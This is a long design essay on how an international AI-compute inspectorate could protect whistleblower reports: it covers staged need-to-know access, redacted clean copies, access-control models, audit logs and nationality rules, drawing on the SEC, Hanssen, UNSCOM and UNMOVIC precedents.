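| Stage | Who acts | Needs to see | Must not see | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Intake clerk | Time of arrival, language and accused state, which the form asks for separately | Text, attachments and contact details | The unopened report with a case number |
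| First reading | Case officer | Text and attachments | Reports assigned to other officers | A list of claims to test |
| Contact with the reporter | Case officer | Her messages and the assessor's questions | The inspectorate's own files on the site | Her answers, reworded |
| Technical assessment | Assessor | The claims, the company's declarations and power records | Her wording, and any means of contacting her | A judgement on the claims, and further questions |
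| Writing the clean copy | Case officer | The raw report and the assessor's judgement | Plans for an inspection | A draft clean copy |
| Release | Release officer | The draft and the assessor's judgement | The raw report, and any means of contacting her | The clean copy to leaders, and a site and a task to inspectors |

The same case officer handles three of the stages so that fewer people see the raw report. At the assumed p of 0.02, the risk of a leak is about 11 percent if a different person handles each stage and six people open the report, but 4 percent if only one case officer and one translator do. A second reader could stop the case officer from burying or altering the report, but would also be one more person who could leak it. Staff can ignore the "must not see" column unless the software enforces it.

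The form asks for the accused state in a separate box, so the intake clerk can choose a case officer without opening the report. If the engineer leaves the box blank, a duty case officer has to open the report to find out which state is accused.

The case officer then turns her story into claims that someone else can test. The assessor might be told only that about 2,000 chips declared as serving customers have been training a model for six weeks. The assessor checks this by comparing the site's power use with what the company has declared. The restart on 14 March would be a valuable clue, but the case officer doesn't have to reveal it. He can ask the assessor for every interruption in the site's power use this year and check for himself whether mid-March is on the list. The assessor never learns which date mattered, though the case officer does learn a little about the inspectorate's records.

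The screenshot is harder to handle because a specialist may need to examine the image itself to judge whether it is genuine, and that specialist then sees part of the raw report. The case officer can crop the image and withhold the rest of the report, and should record the specialist's name with the case.

The release officer reads the draft as the reported state would and tries to work out who wrote the original. Not having seen the raw report helps him, because someone who had seen it might overlook a clue by assuming that everyone already knew it. It also means he can't tell whether the draft is faithful to what the engineer wrote.

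Inspectors need a site and a list of things to check, and much of that list can be the same at every inspection. If they always ask for a full year of cooling records, asking for them at this site does not reveal that the report concerns 14 March.

### What a clean copy loses

Suppose the central paragraph of the engineer's report reads as follows.

> The 2,000 chips we declared for customers have been training a new model for six weeks. The run stopped when the cooling in hall 4 failed, and we restarted it on 14 March. Then our manager wrote to the team, "Book it as customer traffic, same as last time." I've attached a screenshot.

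The case officer might turn it into this.

> At least 1,500 of the chips that the company declares as serving customers have probably spent a month or more training a model. The inspectorate has moderate confidence in this.

The clean copy omits her phrasing and the word "we", which showed that she was on the team. On the numbers assumed earlier, it leaves the state with 120 suspects, everyone who knew about the training run, instead of the three left by the full report.

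The officer had to choose the new figures carefully. At the same assumed speed per chip, 1,500 chips running for 30 days perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is still above the limit of 10²⁴. If he had been more cautious and written "at least 1,000 chips for at least three weeks", the total would have been about 7 × 10²³. Anyone relying on the clean copy would then have concluded that the run only needed approval, and the inspectorate might have dropped a true report because its own officer had made the figures too vague.

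Better rounding can't repair the other losses. Without the manager's message, nothing shows that the company hid the run on purpose, so it can say that someone mislabelled a job. Without the hall number, inspectors have to search the whole site. Readers get the words "moderate confidence" instead of a screenshot they could have judged for themselves. Whether to mention the false log entries is harder to decide. Mentioning them would warn readers that the company's records are unreliable, but it would also cut the number of suspects from 120 to 31. A standing instruction never to rely on a company's job logs would give inspectors the same warning without drawing on her report.

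The best fix is to find the same fact in another source. If the site's power records show weeks of steady heavy use that doesn't look like customer traffic, the inspectorate can present that as its own finding. Leaders then get evidence they can examine, and the reported state can't tell whether an insider prompted the search. This depends on the inspectorate already holding good records, which is least likely for an undeclared data centre.

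### What division costs

Officers who see only their own cases can miss connections between reports. Suppose the inspectorate starts with a 5 percent chance that a site hosts a prohibited run, and that a report like the engineer's is five times as likely if the run exists as if it doesn't. Her report raises the chance to about 21 percent. A second, independent report of the same strength, perhaps from a cooling supplier, raises it to 57 percent. If the two reports go to different case officers, each sees a claim that is probably false, and both might decide against recommending an inspection.

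The opposite mistake, counting one source as two, is also possible. Murphy warns that informants sometimes pass on in good faith what a third party has told them. If the engineer told the supplier about the run, both reports come from the same source, and clean copies might hide this because they leave out how each person knew.

One cross-case analyst could look for such links. UNMOVIC's single intelligence official would have done this routinely, since everything went to him. But an analyst in the triage unit who read every raw report would be the most valuable person in the building for a state to recruit. It would be safer to give the analyst an index that lists the site, the kind of violation, the month and whether the reporter had first-hand knowledge. If two entries match, the case officers involved can compare the details. A state that obtained the index would still learn which of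 its sites were under suspicion, but it would learn much less about who had reported them.

Every handover also takes time. If five handovers take two days each, they delay the engineer's report by ten days, while the chips perform another 7 × 10²³ operations. Urgent cases could have a shorter route in which the case officer, the assessor and the release officer work on the same day, each still seeing only their own part.

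People who pass on information without hearing back also can't learn from their mistakes. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, made this objection to inspectors in Iraq receiving information from governments without sharing any in return. It argued that governments needed to know what inspectors had found so that they could test their sources and supply better information, and it credited two-way exchange with many of the most successful inspections of the 1990s. The argument is weaker for someone who writes to an inspectorate once, but case officers also need to know whether they are judging reports well. The inspectorate can tell them afterwards which claims its inspectors confirmed, and it can do so without telling any government.

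Dividing the work can leave nobody responsible for a serious problem. Between 2005 and 2009, Victoria Police used the barrister Nicola Gobbo as an informant against her own clients. According to the Royal Commission into the Management of Police Informants, the force later acknowledged that information from her handlers had gone to investigators whether or not her conflicts of interest had tainted it. *Detective sergeant says Lawyer X involvement did not compromise defence* (Neilson, 2019) reports that Paul Rowe, an investigator, said he had not raised the conflicts with her because others were managing her full time. Simon Overland, a former senior officer, gave the sterile corridor between handlers and investigators as one reason he was not responsible for her, according to *Former top cop shirks Lawyer X responsibility* (Neilson, 2019).

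Both men were defending their own conduct, so their accounts may overstate how much the corridor explains. An earlier confidential inquiry put most of the blame on poor supervision, which it called "negligence of a high order". But staff in a triage unit could make the same excuse. Suppose the engineer writes that she plans to copy more files tonight. Only the case officer knows she is about to take a serious risk, while the assessor sees an interesting claim and asks for more evidence.

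Murphy proposes a dedicated authorising officer who challenges handlers about the risks they are taking. He criticises an old belief in British policing that a handler's supervisors did not "need to know". The triage unit could make one supervisor responsible for the whole case, with the power to stop all contact. That supervisor could usually work from a log of decisions, but sometimes the danger is visible only in the messages themselves. The supervisor must therefore be able to open them, even though doing so makes the supervisor another reader.

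Leaders may resist the arrangement most, because they have to defend decisions based on evidence they can't see. If the Executive Council votes on an inspection, the engineer's government can call her evidence a rumour, and other members will have only the clean copy to rebut it. In all the precedents, the head of the organisation can get access to confidential information. Blix could read UNMOVIC's intelligence, IAEA staff may disclose confidential information to their director general, and the OPCW's director-general makes the final decision on who needs to know. An AI inspectorate should not follow them here, because its head will probably owe the job to member states.

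A sealed appeal could partly meet the leaders' objection. A Council member who doubts a clean copy could ask a second reader from outside the unit, perhaps a retired judge, to compare it with the raw report. This reader would say only whether the copy is fair and whether the original supports the stated confidence. British courts do something related when the authorities want to keep an informant's identity secret. The authorities must explain the harm disclosure would do, and the court weighs that harm against the public interest in disclosure.

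The appeal would add a reader only in disputed cases. With three readers already and p at 0.02, a fourth raises the risk from about 6 to 8 percent. But a reported state with a seat on the Council could appeal every time, just so that one more person reads the engineer's words. Such a state should not be able to appeal in its own case or help choose the judge. It could still ask an ally to appeal on its behalf, so the Council would also need to limit the number of appeals.

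## Enforcing need-to-know in the case system

A rule about who may read the engineer's report has no effect until someone turns it into a permission, a setting in the case system that lets one named person open one file and keeps everybody else out. Proposals tend to skip this step. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, want authorities that receive reports from AI companies to have systems for keeping them confidential, but they don't specify who inside the authority may open one. Encryption makes a stolen disk unreadable, but it doesn't settle who may read the report, because the case system still has to decrypt it for somebody.

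### A rule that never reached the software

The commissioners of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decide some of the cases that the agency brings. To keep this fair, the enforcement staff who prosecute a case generally may not help decide it, and a separate adjudication group writes the memoranda advising the commissioners. According to the SEC's *Commission Statement Relating to Certain Administrative Adjudications* (2022), the databases that held these memoranda lacked the setting that would have kept enforcement staff out.

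Enforcement's administrative staff could open the adjudication group's memoranda without breaking in, and they picked up some of them while collecting their own division's memoranda for its case files. They emailed these to colleagues, who uploaded many of them to a database open to all enforcement staff. A follow-up statement, SEC (2023), describes two further leaks. Staff added two of the memoranda to a separate database kept by the New York office, and 13 weekly status reports to senior enforcement staff mentioned adjudication matters by mistake. Correcting the original setting would not have removed any of these copies.

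The SEC's review team interviewed more than 250 people and analysed over 25 million rows of access logs. Besides the two cases in the 2022 statement, it found 28 pending matters in which enforcement staff had opened memoranda about the specific case, and 61 in which they had opened only general ones. It found no evidence that anyone prosecuting the 28 had read the specific memoranda before the commissioners voted. The team wasn't fully independent because it worked under the general counsel, whose office had written the memoranda, though an outside firm helped with the analysis. The SEC dismissed the proceedings anyway. CCH reports that 42 respondents benefited, while Insurance Journal's *SEC to Dismiss 42 Enforcement Cases After Internal Data Mishap* (2023) gives the figure as 42 cases.

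Dismissing a case repairs some of the damage to a defendant, but the triage unit would have no equivalent remedy for the engineer. It would also need to notice such a fault much sooner than the SEC did. SEC staff were opening the memoranda by December 2017, and the agency discovered the problem only after September 2021. A weekly test, in which someone logs in with an ordinary account and tries to open restricted files, would probably have found the fault.

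### Three models of access

Computer scientists have developed several general schemes for deciding who may open which records, and three of them suit different parts of the triage unit's problem.

The Bell–LaPadula model, developed in the 1970s for military computers, assigns every file a level of secrecy and every person a clearance. People may not open files above their clearance ("no read up"), and someone working with a secret file may not save text from it at a lower level ("no write down"). In the triage unit, the raw report could have the highest level, the clean copy a middle one and the index of cases the lowest. An inspector cleared only for clean copies could not open the engineer's original.

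Clearance levels alone can't enforce need-to-know among the case officers, who all need the highest clearance. With 12 officers and 100 reports, levels would allow 1,200 pairings of officer and report, when the unit needs only 100. The full model can fix this by attaching a category to each file, so that an officer needs both the clearance and the category for that case. But writing a clean copy means moving text down a level, which the model forbids, so the release officer has to be an approved exception. The model also protects secrecy but does little to stop tampering, and even allows someone with a low clearance to add text to a secret file that he can't read. The unit should therefore store each raw report in a form that nobody can edit, and keep officers' notes separately.

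David Brewer and Michael Nash published their access-control model for financial consultants in 1989. A consultant who has read one bank's confidential file may not open a rival bank's, but may still open an oil company's. Access does not depend on rank. A newcomer can start with any company's file, but is then barred from the files of that company's competitors.

For the triage unit, reported states take the place of the banks. An officer who has read a report about one state can't open reports about its rivals, so a single compromised officer can't sell several rival governments the names of their critics. However, the model doesn't restrict access by nationality, so a citizen of the reported state who hasn't read any reports yet could open the engineer's report.

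Attribute-based access control can include this and much else. Each time someone tries to open a file, the software computes the answer from facts about the person, the file and the moment. For a raw report, all of these conditions might have to hold:

- The person is a case officer.
- The supervisor has assigned this case to that person.
- The person is not a citizen of the reported state.
- The person has read no report about one of its rivals.
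- The assignment has begun and has not expired.

If any of these facts is missing, the software should refuse access. This is a problem when a reporter leaves the box for the accused state blank, because the duty officer who opens the report may find that it concerns the officer's own state. The software can then close the file only after the officer has read it.

The scheme also depends on sound personnel and case-assignment records. A personnel clerk who enters someone's citizenship incorrectly, or a supervisor who assigns a case to a friend, can give the wrong person access to a file without changing the security settings. The unit should protect those records as carefully as the reports.

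### Four case officers and five reports

In this invented example, states A, B and C are rivals, and the unit has four case officers. Ines is a citizen of A and Jonas of B, while Kofi and Lena come from states that nobody has accused. The software applies the conditions above, including the ban on officers reading reports about their own states, whether or not that ban is justified. Each row of the table shows who could still take a new report about each state after the officer in the second column has read the report in the first column.

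| Report | Reader | Eligible for A | Eligible for B | Eligible for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Nobody | Jonas, Kofi, Lena | Ines, Kofi, Lena | All four |
| 1, about A | Kofi | Jonas, Kofi, Lena | Ines, Lena | Ines, Jonas, Lena |
| 2, about C | Ines | Jonas, Kofi, Lena | Lena | Ines, Jonas, Lena |
| 3, about A | Lena | Jonas, Kofi, Lena | Nobody | Ines, Jonas |
| 4, about C | Jonas | Kofi, Lena | Nobody | Ines, Jonas |
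| 5, about B | Nobody | Kofi, Lena | Nobody | Ines, Jonas |

Eligibility alone doesn't let an officer open a file. After four readings, Kofi can open only report 1, Ines only report 2, Lena only report 3 and Jonas only report 4. Under Bell–LaPadula levels without categories, all four officers could have opened all five reports.

The unit lost its last available reader for state B when Lena opened report 3, but nobody noticed until report 5 arrived. If the supervisor had given report 3 to Kofi, who had already read about state A, Lena could have read report 5. The software should therefore warn the supervisor before any assignment that would leave a state without a reader. Always giving state A's reports to Kofi also has a drawback, because he would learn who every reporter there is.

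Once the mistake has happened, someone has to break a rule. Letting Kofi read about a second state would be better than letting Jonas read about his own. Kofi could do more harm if he knew about reporters in two rival states, but Jonas would be reading the report that his own government most wants to see.

The Brewer–Nash rule also requires many staff. If 20 states were all rivals, and the unit wanted two eligible officers for each to cover holidays and illness, it would need 40 officers. Dividing the states into five groups of four, and applying the rule only within each group, would cut this to eight, before any limits based on citizenship. Each officer could then read reports about up to five states. A small unit would probably have to accept this wider access, or apply the rule only to the few states most likely to recruit its staff.

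### Ways around a correct permission

Even if the permissions on the engineer's file are correct, someone may learn what is in it by another route. *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, 2002) describes in detail many such routes in the FBI's old case system, Automated Case Support, introduced in 1995. Agents could restrict a case to the people working on it or to the office that had opened it, and the software automatically restricted some kinds of case, including those about informants.

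**Search.** FBI staff who uploaded a restricted document often filled in a short description that anyone could read. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent spying for Russia, found these descriptions "very revealing". In the triage unit, a description such as "restart after cooling fault" would identify the engineer even if the report itself stayed locked. Search results can also reveal information, since a hit for "hall 4" confirms that somebody has written about it.

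Hiding the hits causes a different problem. In Sentinel, the FBI's newer system, a search for words in a file marked "Prohibited Access" produces a false negative, according to an internal analysis quoted by Grassley (2025), a US senator who objects to the FBI hiding records this way. O'Leary (2026), in written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, says the marking is meant to keep out people without a need to know. Both concerns apply to the triage unit. If it hides reports from officers without a need to know, an honest officer who searches for earlier reports about a site may find none and wrongly conclude that the engineer is the only person to have reported it. The older FBI system had a sensible compromise for some files, called the "silent hit". The searcher saw nothing, but the agent in charge of the case received a notice and could decide whether to contact the searcher.

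**Copies and backups.** An FBI document could belong to two files, restricted in one and open in the other. Details of informants, including their identities, ended up in open administrative files this way. The triage unit can avoid this by attaching the permission to the document itself, so that every copy in the system carries it. Restoring a backup can also bring back permissions that have been withdrawn. If the supervisor takes an officer off the engineer's case on Wednesday, and an administrator restores Tuesday's backup after the server fails on Friday, the officer regains access unless the system checks permissions against a current list kept elsewhere.

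**Translators.** A translator needs the engineer's words, but not her contact details or the rest of the case. The system can show one message at a time and withdraw it when the translation is finished. Translation software that stores past sentences for reuse is a less obvious risk. If all the translators share one store, the sentence about the cooling fault may appear on a colleague's screen months later.

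An administrator who can reset a case officer's password can log in as that officer, and the log will record the administrator's actions as the officer's. The FBI once found a password-breaking program on Hanssen's computer. He said he had needed the administrator's password to install a colour printer, and the FBI did not discipline him. The triage unit should have different people run the server and grant access, and could require two administrators to act together.

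In 1993, after changing jobs, Hanssen returned to his former section and used a system he had built there to print summaries of double-agent cases. He later spent six years at the State Department in a post that took a few hours a day, and for much of that time he had a terminal connected to the whole case system. If a permission belongs to a case assignment and expires with it, nobody has to remember to remove it when an officer moves on, although the officer will still know what was in the reports.

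**Emergency access.** If the engineer writes at night that security guards are searching her desk, and her case officer is on a plane, somebody else has to read the message. The FBI had a similar problem when nobody with access to a restricted file was available. Hospitals often let a doctor open a closed patient record in an emergency by giving a reason, which alerts a supervisor. The triage unit could do the same, limiting access to one file for a few hours, and a reviewer from outside the unit could check the reason the next day. Citizens of the reported state should stay excluded even then, so the duty roster must always include someone who is not a citizen of that state.

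An organisation under pressure may also remove many restrictions at once. On 10 October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, the FBI announced that it would lift many of its restrictions that evening because they had slowed the investigation. Users had less than a day to ask for exceptions. Informant files stayed restricted, but the commission thought that other files containing information from informants had probably become open. It accepted that the decision might be defensible but objected that the FBI had made it with almost no input from its security staff. The safest design for the triage unit would have no command that opens a whole class of reports at once.

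Access controls don't protect reports if staff don't use them. One specialist at an FBI research facility estimated that half the agents she supported had not known they could restrict a case. Once she told them, they asked her to restrict about half of theirs. Raw reports in the triage unit should therefore be restricted by default, so that an officer who forgets the settings does not expose them. Agents in the FBI's New York office knew the system well enough to distrust it and kept much of their intelligence material out of it. Events partly vindicated them, since Hanssen put only two of their human sources in jeopardy, while the Washington office lost many. But other units built private databases that the FBI's security staff did not supervise, and a case officer who keeps the engineer's messages in a personal notebook leaves no log.

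### Hanssen's searches

Hanssen spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia, with long breaks, from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. He betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed, according to *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003). The review came from the Office of the Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US Department of Justice (DOJ), which includes the FBI.

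In his last years as a spy, Hanssen used the case system to check whether the FBI suspected him. He searched for his own name in several spellings, his home address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. In the spring of 1999, he found documents about the FBI's search for a Russian spy inside US intelligence. The spy was Hanssen, but the FBI was investigating a CIA officer, whose name Hanssen learned within a day. The FBI had meant to keep that investigation out of the system, but staff had uploaded the documents by mistake.

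The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs found that Hanssen used only his ordinary access rights to open documents in the case system. About 500 of those documents should have had tighter restrictions, but many of the others were open to staff generally. Headquarters staff like him could also override restrictions.

The system recorded all of this, but the FBI did not look at the logs because it reviewed them only after an allegation of wrongdoing. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that a review would have marked Hanssen as someone worth investigating. This judgement benefits from hindsight, but it is convincing for the searches on his own name and package sites, which he would have struggled to explain innocently. He might have stopped searching if he had known that someone was reading the logs. That too would have helped the FBI, because he would no longer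 have known whether it was close to catching him.

The DOJ inspector general recommended that the FBI set up immediate alerts for unauthorized attempts to open sensitive cases, and a check for staff who use the case system to find out whether they are under investigation. At the time, the FBI relied on agents to review who had opened their cases, so agents learned of an intrusion only after it happened. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) reports considerable progress on the system's security, but the FBI had classified the details of its monitoring, so outsiders can't judge how good the monitoring was.

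The 2007 review also covers Leandro Aragoncillo, an intelligence analyst who joined the FBI after Hanssen's arrest. He downloaded and printed 101 sensitive documents about the Philippines and sent them to current and former officials there. In November 2004, a colleague walking past his desk saw "Philippines" and "corruption" highlighted on his screen, although his group worked on terrorism. She reported it the same day. The security officer doubted there was a problem, because anyone in the room could see the screen, but he promised some monitoring. The FBI arrested Aragoncillo ten months later. Better logs would not have helped much if the person receiving the alert had reacted the same way.

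### What log review can and cannot catch

A log can record who opened which report, when and from which computer, and what they searched for, printed or copied. Reviewers can use it to spot an officer who opens cases outside his assignments, prints far more than his colleagues or keeps searching for one company. They can also look for refused attempts to open files, which are especially useful when permissions are strict, because an officer who is curious about someone else's case will be refused when he tries to open it.

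Software that flags any unusual behaviour produces many false alarms. Suppose 40 staff each perform 50 actions a day, and the software flags 1 percent of those actions. Reviewers then get 20 alerts a day, or 400 in a month of 20 working days. An insider who makes one suspicious search a month accounts for one of those alerts, and tired reviewers may dismiss it. A few narrow rules, such as an alert whenever staff search for their own names, would produce far fewer alerts and would have caught Hanssen.

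The reviewers should work outside the triage unit and have no access to the reports. They also need a copy of the log that the unit's administrators can't alter. But the log is dangerous, because it shows which officers read reports about which state, and a logged search for "cooling fault hall 4" repeats the detail that could expose the engineer. The software could compare searches with a fixed list of warning signs and show the reviewers the text of only those that match. The reviewers would then miss any warning sign not on the list.

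A log cannot expose a case officer who opens the engineer's report as part of his job, reads it once and memorises the sentence about the cooling fault, because his entry looks the same as a loyal officer's. He could also photograph the screen with a phone, or hear the detail from a colleague at lunch, which was one of the ways Hanssen collected information.

If the engineer's government later arrests her, the log can show who had opened her report. In the 1980s, after the Soviet Union arrested two of the FBI's most important sources, a task force tried to find out which FBI employees had had access to their cases. The records were too poor to show this, so the FBI investigated none of the employees who knew about the two men.

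## Which nationalities may read a report

The case system can block staff from opening reports against their own state, but someone must first decide whether it should. International bodies are supposed to employ people who no longer answer to their governments, and restricting access by nationality implies that some of them still do.

### What the staffing law allows

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or accept instructions from any government, and forbids governments to try to influence them. Article 101 makes efficiency, competence and integrity the main grounds for hiring, with due regard to recruiting from as wide a geographical area as possible. UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2002) cites this standard for its own weapons inspectors. The IAEA's Statute and the Chemical Weapons Convention have very similar clauses. The Convention also limits staff jobs to citizens of its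 member states, and the IAEA may consider each member's contributions when hiring.

These clauses cover hiring and conduct, not who handles which file, so they don't stop a supervisor from giving the engineer's report to a Kenyan officer instead of an American one. The American could still object that she has promised to take no orders from Washington and the rule treats her as if she might. If she lost a promotion because she handled fewer important cases, she could take the inspectorate to an administrative tribunal, where staff of international bodies bring complaints against their employers. The inspectorate would probably reply that a judge steps aside from a relative's case without anyone calling the judge corrupt. That is a fair answer, although a tie to a country is much looser than a tie to a relative.

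Refusing to hire certain nationalities is harder to defend than reassigning a file. A triage unit that never employed Americans or Chinese would turn away qualified people for a reason unrelated to merit, even if the rest of the inspectorate recruited widely. But the drafters of an AI inspectorate's founding treaty could write the rule into it. That would be safer than waiting for a tribunal to decide the first complaint against the rule, when reporters may already be relying on it.

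### UNSCOM's borrowed staff

The UN Security Council set up UNSCOM in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find Iraq's banned weapons and have them destroyed. Ewen Buchanan joined it in 1995 and later became UNMOVIC's public information officer. Inspections went on until 1998, although Buchanan recalls in his *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* (2001) that the whole task was supposed to take six months.

UNSCOM began with voluntary contributions of money and people from governments instead of a regular budget. Governments lent it nearly all its professional staff and kept paying them, while the UN paid only support staff such as secretaries and travel clerks. Buchanan had already left the British Foreign Office when UNSCOM asked the Foreign Office to find somebody. A colleague there offered him the job, and Britain paid his salary.

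Secondment let UNSCOM ask a government for a photo interpreter for six months and skip the UN's slow hiring procedures. UNSCOM also needed skills that few people outside governments have. Charles Duelfer, a US State Department official who was UNSCOM's deputy chairman from 1993, asked where else anyone would find ballistic missile experts. "The Red Cross doesn't have these things," he said (Duelfer, 2000, *Interview with Charles Duelfer*). UNSCOM sometimes asked for a particular person, but often it named the skills it wanted and let the government choose whom to send.

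This gave governments partial control over the balance of nationalities. Many said they had nobody to spare or couldn't afford to send anyone, and the teams leaned towards what Buchanan calls "western Anglo-Saxon" countries. Everyone understood that the deputy chairman would be an American. In 1997, Russia proposed having five deputies, one for each permanent member of the Security Council, supposedly to make UNSCOM more efficient, but the proposal failed.

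UNSCOM staff signed an agreement not to take instructions from governments or share information without permission. When an interviewer asked Duelfer how much information staff took home anyway, he answered, "Frankly, a lot." Buchanan thought such leaks were impossible to police. Some of the sharing was legitimate. If UNSCOM wanted Russian experts to assess an Iraqi engine, it had to let them see the engine. The United States, Canada, Britain and Australia ran Gateway, an office in Bahrain where inspectors on their way to Iraq could get maps, cameras and a secure room to plan in. Duelfer did not doubt that the four governments learned something from the conversations there.

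In early 1999, American newspapers reported much more than this, including one operation that UNSCOM knew about. In 1996 and 1997, inspectors carried commercial equipment that recorded the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces, according to *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999). The recordings then went by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. UNSCOM wanted to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons, but the units that hid them also protected Saddam. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed interception equipment in Iraq at UNSCOM's request. It passed on the material that mattered for disarmament to Duelfer and to Richard Butler, then UNSCOM's chairman, and kept the rest, according to *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* in Arms Control Today. Sources in the UN Secretary-General's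 office told reporters that information gained this way had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes on Iraq in December 1998. American officials described the intelligence as a byproduct of the inspections and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam, according to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999).

UNSCOM apparently did not know about the other operation. Gellman (1999), citing unnamed officials and classified documents, reported that US intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in UN teams for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the technicians were installing a system that sent pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras to Baghdad. They hid antennas in it to pick up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. A White House spokesman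 acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but said this was to support UNSCOM. He would not say whether UNSCOM had been told, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. Butler and his predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, denied knowing about the operation.

Iraq had been complaining about spies since 1991, and in October 1997 it banned American inspectors. It stopped all inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October. UNSCOM's staff left just before the December air strikes and never went back. The newspaper reports came out later, so they can't have caused the break, and Iraq also wanted UNSCOM gone because it was hiding things and wanted an end to sanctions. But the reports made Iraq's complaint much harder to dismiss. Arms Control Today wrote that they might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility, and the Security Council replaced the commission in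 December 1999.

Iraq was also recruiting UNSCOM's staff, and one of its recruits could have seriously harmed a defector. In August 1995, Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of many of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Ekeus went to Amman to question him and had an UNSCOM translator brought from Baghdad. Kamel asked where the translator came from and, on hearing "Syria", became agitated and demanded that the man leave, because Iraq had been paying a Syrian translator at UNSCOM. Duelfer investigated and was not sure this was the translator Iraq had paid, but he was certain that Iraq had also paid another person on the UN payroll.

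Kamel's position was close to the engineer's. He was about to tell an inspectorate his government's secrets, and the person translating for him may have been working for that government. Keeping Iraqis out of the room would not have helped, because the suspect was Syrian. Nor would a rule against secondment, since the other recruit Duelfer describes was on the UN's own payroll.

Duelfer even argued that secondees are easier to control than UN employees. If a secondee misbehaved, he could call their government and have them back in their capital in two days. Firing a UN employee was close to impossible, because the evidence might be a defector's word, which the employee could deny. All Duelfer could do was move suspects away from sensitive work. His argument is reasonable for an inspector who has seen a missile factory, but much weaker for an officer who has read the engineer's report, because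 sending him home delivers what he knows to his government. The triage unit can get most of the benefit by making it easy to withdraw an officer's access to reports without proving a charge or ending his employment.

### What UNMOVIC changed

A UN panel reviewed the inspections in early 1999 and recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. UNMOVIC followed this advice. According to its *Observations and Lessons Learned*, headquarters staff had long-term UN contracts and inspectors had short-term ones.

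By the time inspections resumed in 2002, UNMOVIC had about 270 staff from 44 countries, roughly three times as many countries as UNSCOM had drawn on. MacAskill's *Blix offers assurances on 'spies'* reports that 27 came from the United States, 25 from France, 22 from Russia and 13 from Britain. Together the four made up 32 percent of the staff, and no country had more than 10 percent. The UN paid them all from a share of Iraq's oil revenue.

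The break with secondment was incomplete, because governments still supplied about half the staff. A UN salary removes one source of a government's influence over its citizens, but someone on leave from a defence ministry may still want to go back there and be promoted. When Iraq's foreign minister asked Blix to guarantee that there would be no more spies, Blix replied that he could never guarantee that nobody had infiltrated his team.

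The reform also left UNMOVIC with less experience. Only a quarter of the team had worked for UNSCOM, which in Duelfer's opinion knew more about Iraq's weapons by 1995 than any government did. The new inspectors tended to be scientific specialists who had to learn how to search for hidden weapons. Some Security Council members wanted to go further and exclude experienced arms-control professionals to placate Iraq, according to the Washington Institute, an American research organisation. Blix resisted this. An AI inspectorate could expect similar pressure, because a government with something to hide can accuse the people most likely to find it of bias.

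UNMOVIC may also have lost access to intelligence. Governments had given UNSCOM satellite photographs and access to defectors, which Buchanan says they would never have dreamt of doing two years earlier. In 2001 he doubted they would do it again after the spying allegations. This was one official's forecast, and Blix's one-way rule may also have discouraged some exchanges. But the triage unit would have a similar problem. It can check the engineer's story much better if governments share what they know about the site, and they will hesitate to do so if they distrust the unit's staff.

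UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq only from 2002 to 2003, too briefly to show whether the new contracts made them more loyal. The contracts did make it harder to accuse inspectors of working for their governments. UNMOVIC concluded that an inspection agency must be independent and be seen as independent. This matters even more for the triage unit, because an engineer who thinks its staff work for her government will not write to it.

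### Five rules and three reports

An inspectorate could use nationality in at least five ways to decide who may read a report. This section compares them using three hypothetical reports. The engineer's report accuses the United States, where her company is based. A technician in Shenzhen accuses China in a report written in Chinese. An electrician accuses a small country allied with the United States, after wiring a hall full of undeclared chips there for an American customer.

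The example assumes a unit with 12 case officers. Three are American and three are Chinese. One comes from the small ally and two from other close American allies, and all of these allies share intelligence with the United States and one another. The last three come from states with no such ties to either side. For simplicity, the example also assumes that only the United States and China have frontier AI developers, meaning companies that build the most capable models.

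Suppose that an officer who reads a report about their own state has a 10 percent chance of passing it to that state. The chance is 5 percent for a citizen of a state that shares intelligence with the reported state, and 2 percent for everyone else. These numbers are invented. The unit picks a reader at random from those the rule allows. The table shows the chance that the reported state learns what is in the report.

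| Who may read | Report on the United States | Report on China | Report on the small ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 4.8% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Anyone except citizens of the reported state | 3.0% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Only citizens of states without frontier developers | 3.5% | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| One American and one Chinese officer together | 11.8% | 11.8% | 6.9% |
| One of three officers whom all member states have approved | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

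**Ignoring nationality** is the only option that assumes officers will keep their oath of independence. The unit can give each report to whoever understands it best, and no one can tell from the choice of reader who is accused. Nationality is also an unreliable guide to loyalty, as the Syrian translator shows. If every officer had the same 2 percent chance of leaking, all the single-reader rules in the table would carry a 2 percent risk, and choosing readers by nationality would not reduce it. But the Soviet Union and Hungary both worked mainly through their own citizens, because they could appeal to these people's patriotism or threaten their careers. A technician in Shenzhen may also decide not to write if there is a one in four chance that a Chinese citizen will open the report.

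**Excluding citizens of the reported state** removes the officers that state can most easily pressure. It also protects those officers, because they can't hand over a file they can't open, even if someone threatens their parents. Although the rule works well for the report about China, it works badly for the one about the small ally, because three Americans can still read the electrician's report. That report concerns an American customer, and the US government shares intelligence with the electrician's government.

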